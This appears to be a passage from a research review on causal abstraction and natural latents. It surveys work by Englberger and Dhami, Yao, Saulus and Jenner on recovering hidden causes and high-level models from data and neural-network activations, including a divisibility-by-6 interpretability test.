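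Englberger and Dhami also work out which simplifications of a causal graph preserve its interventional questions. We can merge variables. We can also delete a variable and connect its causes to its effects, unless it directly affects two or more others. A natural latent that is a common cause of two observables does this, so there is also a causal reason to keep it. Englberger and Dhami also describe cases they count as strong but not constructive abstractions, such as three concepts stored along three directions in a plane. These cases would count against Beckers and Halpern's conjecture.

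We can thus write both frameworks in the notation of category theory. The translatability theorem needs more than a shared notation, because it compares Alice's latent with every mediator that Bob might use. The general definitions of abstraction contain no such comparison, and no one seems to have published a derivation of the theorem from them.

### Recovering hidden causes from several views

Researchers in *causal representation learning* try to recover hidden causal variables from raw data such as images. In one branch, the learner sees several views of the same scene. Dingling Yao and colleagues proved that a learner can recover the group of hidden variables that the views share, up to an invertible relabelling. Their central assumption is that each view is an invertible function of the hidden variables that generate it.

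The assumption that each view reveals all its hidden variables implies redundancy, because each view then reveals the shared variables. Wentworth and Lorell treat redundancy as a condition that a latent may or may not meet, while here it follows from how the data are generated. The assumption is strong, since in most photographs some objects are hidden behind others.

However, mediation can fail. Suppose two cameras film a street, and both show whether it is day or night. Only the first shows the sky, and only the second shows the road. Rain usually makes the road wet, so even if we know that it is night, the first camera helps us predict what the second will show. If it rains half the time, and the road is wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't, the mediation error is 0.53 bits. The shared variable, day or night, is recoverable but is not a natural latent.

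A variable also isn't causal just because it is shared. Both newspapers report the election result, but we can't tell from it whether one copies the other. In later work, Yao and colleagues argue that many methods in the field succeed by exploiting known regularities across datasets, and that these regularities need not be causal.

Some methods do use interventions. Xiusi Li and colleagues (2025) study pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention that may change several hidden variables at once. They show how finely such data can separate the variables. If every intervention that changes the temperature of a room also changes its humidity, the learner can identify the two only as a block. The right level of abstraction then depends on which interventions are available, not on what different parts of the world have in common.

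### Discovering a causal model without a hypothesis

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, by Théo Saulus and colleagues, goes further and tries to learn the whole high-level model from low-level measurements. It assumes that low-level variables influence one another only through a small number of hidden *factors*. In a neural network, some neurons would feed into a factor, which would then affect some later neurons.

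If we knew the factors, we could drop the neurons and keep only a causal model of the factors. Saulus and colleagues prove that this model is a uniform transformation of the original, so the two routes to a prediction agree for any probabilities of the contexts. Setting a neuron to a fixed value usually changes the rule that computes a factor rather than fixing the factor itself, much as the interventionals of Geiger and colleagues do.

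To find the factors, they assume that each one has *anchors*, meaning at least one variable that feeds into it and no other factor, and at least one that it alone affects. Suppose one factor affects neurons $a$ and $b$, and another affects $b$ and $c$. Three earlier neurons have these effects:

| Earlier neuron | Feeds into | Affects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first factor | $a$, $b$ |
| 2 | second factor | $b$, $c$ |
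| 3 | both factors | $a$, $b$, $c$ |

Neurons 1 and 2 are anchors. Their sets of effects are the smallest in the table, so a researcher who knows only which neurons affect which can identify them and determine what each factor does. If we had only neuron 3, a single factor would explain everything. Saulus and colleagues prove that, with anchors on both sides, the pattern of connections determines the factors uniquely, apart from their order. A factor's values are harder to determine, but if each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs, its values are unique up to scale and shift.

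A factor is like a mediator with a causal direction, because influence from earlier to later neurons must pass through factors. It need not be redundant, so the staircase variable could be a factor even though neither switch alone reveals it. The uniqueness result resembles the translatability theorem, since two agents who fitted such models to the same system would find matching factors. But both agents would have to use factors with anchors, whereas in the translatability theorem only Alice's latent has to be natural, and Bob can use any mediator.

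The method needs further assumptions to recover a unique graph from data. The low-level variables must have no hidden common causes, the independences in the data must reflect the causal graph rather than an accidental cancellation, and the researcher must know the number of factors. On artificial systems that met these conditions, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly mixing the true or learned factors generally gave correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7, so the method recovers more than just the space containing the factors.

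To test real networks, Saulus and colleagues trained five small neural networks to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6, which a person would do by checking whether it is divisible by 2 and by 3. They then fitted three factors to the activations of each network's 96 hidden neurons. On a measure that detects non-linear relationships, the factors scored 0.72 on average for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. One factor's ordinary correlation with divisibility by 2 averaged 0.80.

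The evidence for divisibility by 3 is much weaker, with a score of 0.32. A factor that tracked only the final answer would have a correlation of about 0.63 with divisibility by 3, so 0.32 is little reason to think the networks compute it separately. The networks may use another method, as Saulus and colleagues acknowledge. The assumption about hidden common causes also looks doubtful here, because the digits of the number affect all the neurons in the first layer but are not among the 96 measured variables.

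The test correlated factors with concepts but did not check whether changing a factor changes the network's answer. Saulus and colleagues leave such steering experiments to future work. An obvious next step would be an interchange intervention on the factor for divisibility by 2. Making 9 look even should change the answer from "no" to "yes", but making 7 look even should leave the answer unchanged.

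### Abstractions of computations

Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023) starts with a computation that moves from one memory state to the next. An abstraction of it discards some of the memory but can still take its own steps, and it must pass the same step-by-step check as Jenner's locally consistent abstractions. This is the idea of causal abstraction, with computational steps in place of interventions.

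The full computation passes this test, and so does a summary with only one state. Jenner therefore adds that an abstraction should be as small as possible and should predict some chosen aspect of the output. Suppose a dial with 12 numbers moves forward one place at each step. Two abstract states, odd and even, are enough to predict whether it will show an even number, because they alternate. We would need to keep all 12 numbers to predict whether it will show 0.

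Jenner offered no theorems or experiments at first. He later showed that, in the exact case, there is always a unique smallest abstraction that keeps the desired information, but he did not consider this important progress. Requiring perfect consistency often means keeping the full computation, as when we want to know whether the dial will show 0. He expected most useful abstractions to be approximate, which would require a probability distribution over inputs or memory states. The framework also had no way to combine several low-level steps into one.

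The natural latent over two successive readings of the same dial, by contrast, is the full number whatever we want to predict, because each reading determines the next and the previous one. When the dial moved by random odd amounts, the natural latent was only whether the number was odd or even, which is also a consistent abstraction in Jenner's sense. It held less information in that case because the randomness erased everything else about the starting position.

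Jenner suggests that this may be an important difference between his approach and Wentworth's, since a fully known deterministic computation has no noise to wipe out its details. But he allows that a deeper version of Wentworth's ideas might carry over, and that what counts as a good abstraction might depend on the inputs. For example, a part of a network that detects trees in photographs might not count as a tree detector if the network received only random pixels. He also speculates that the two approaches might eventually converge. Judging by the dial, it may be best to look first at computations in which noise erases the details that the abstract steps don't need.
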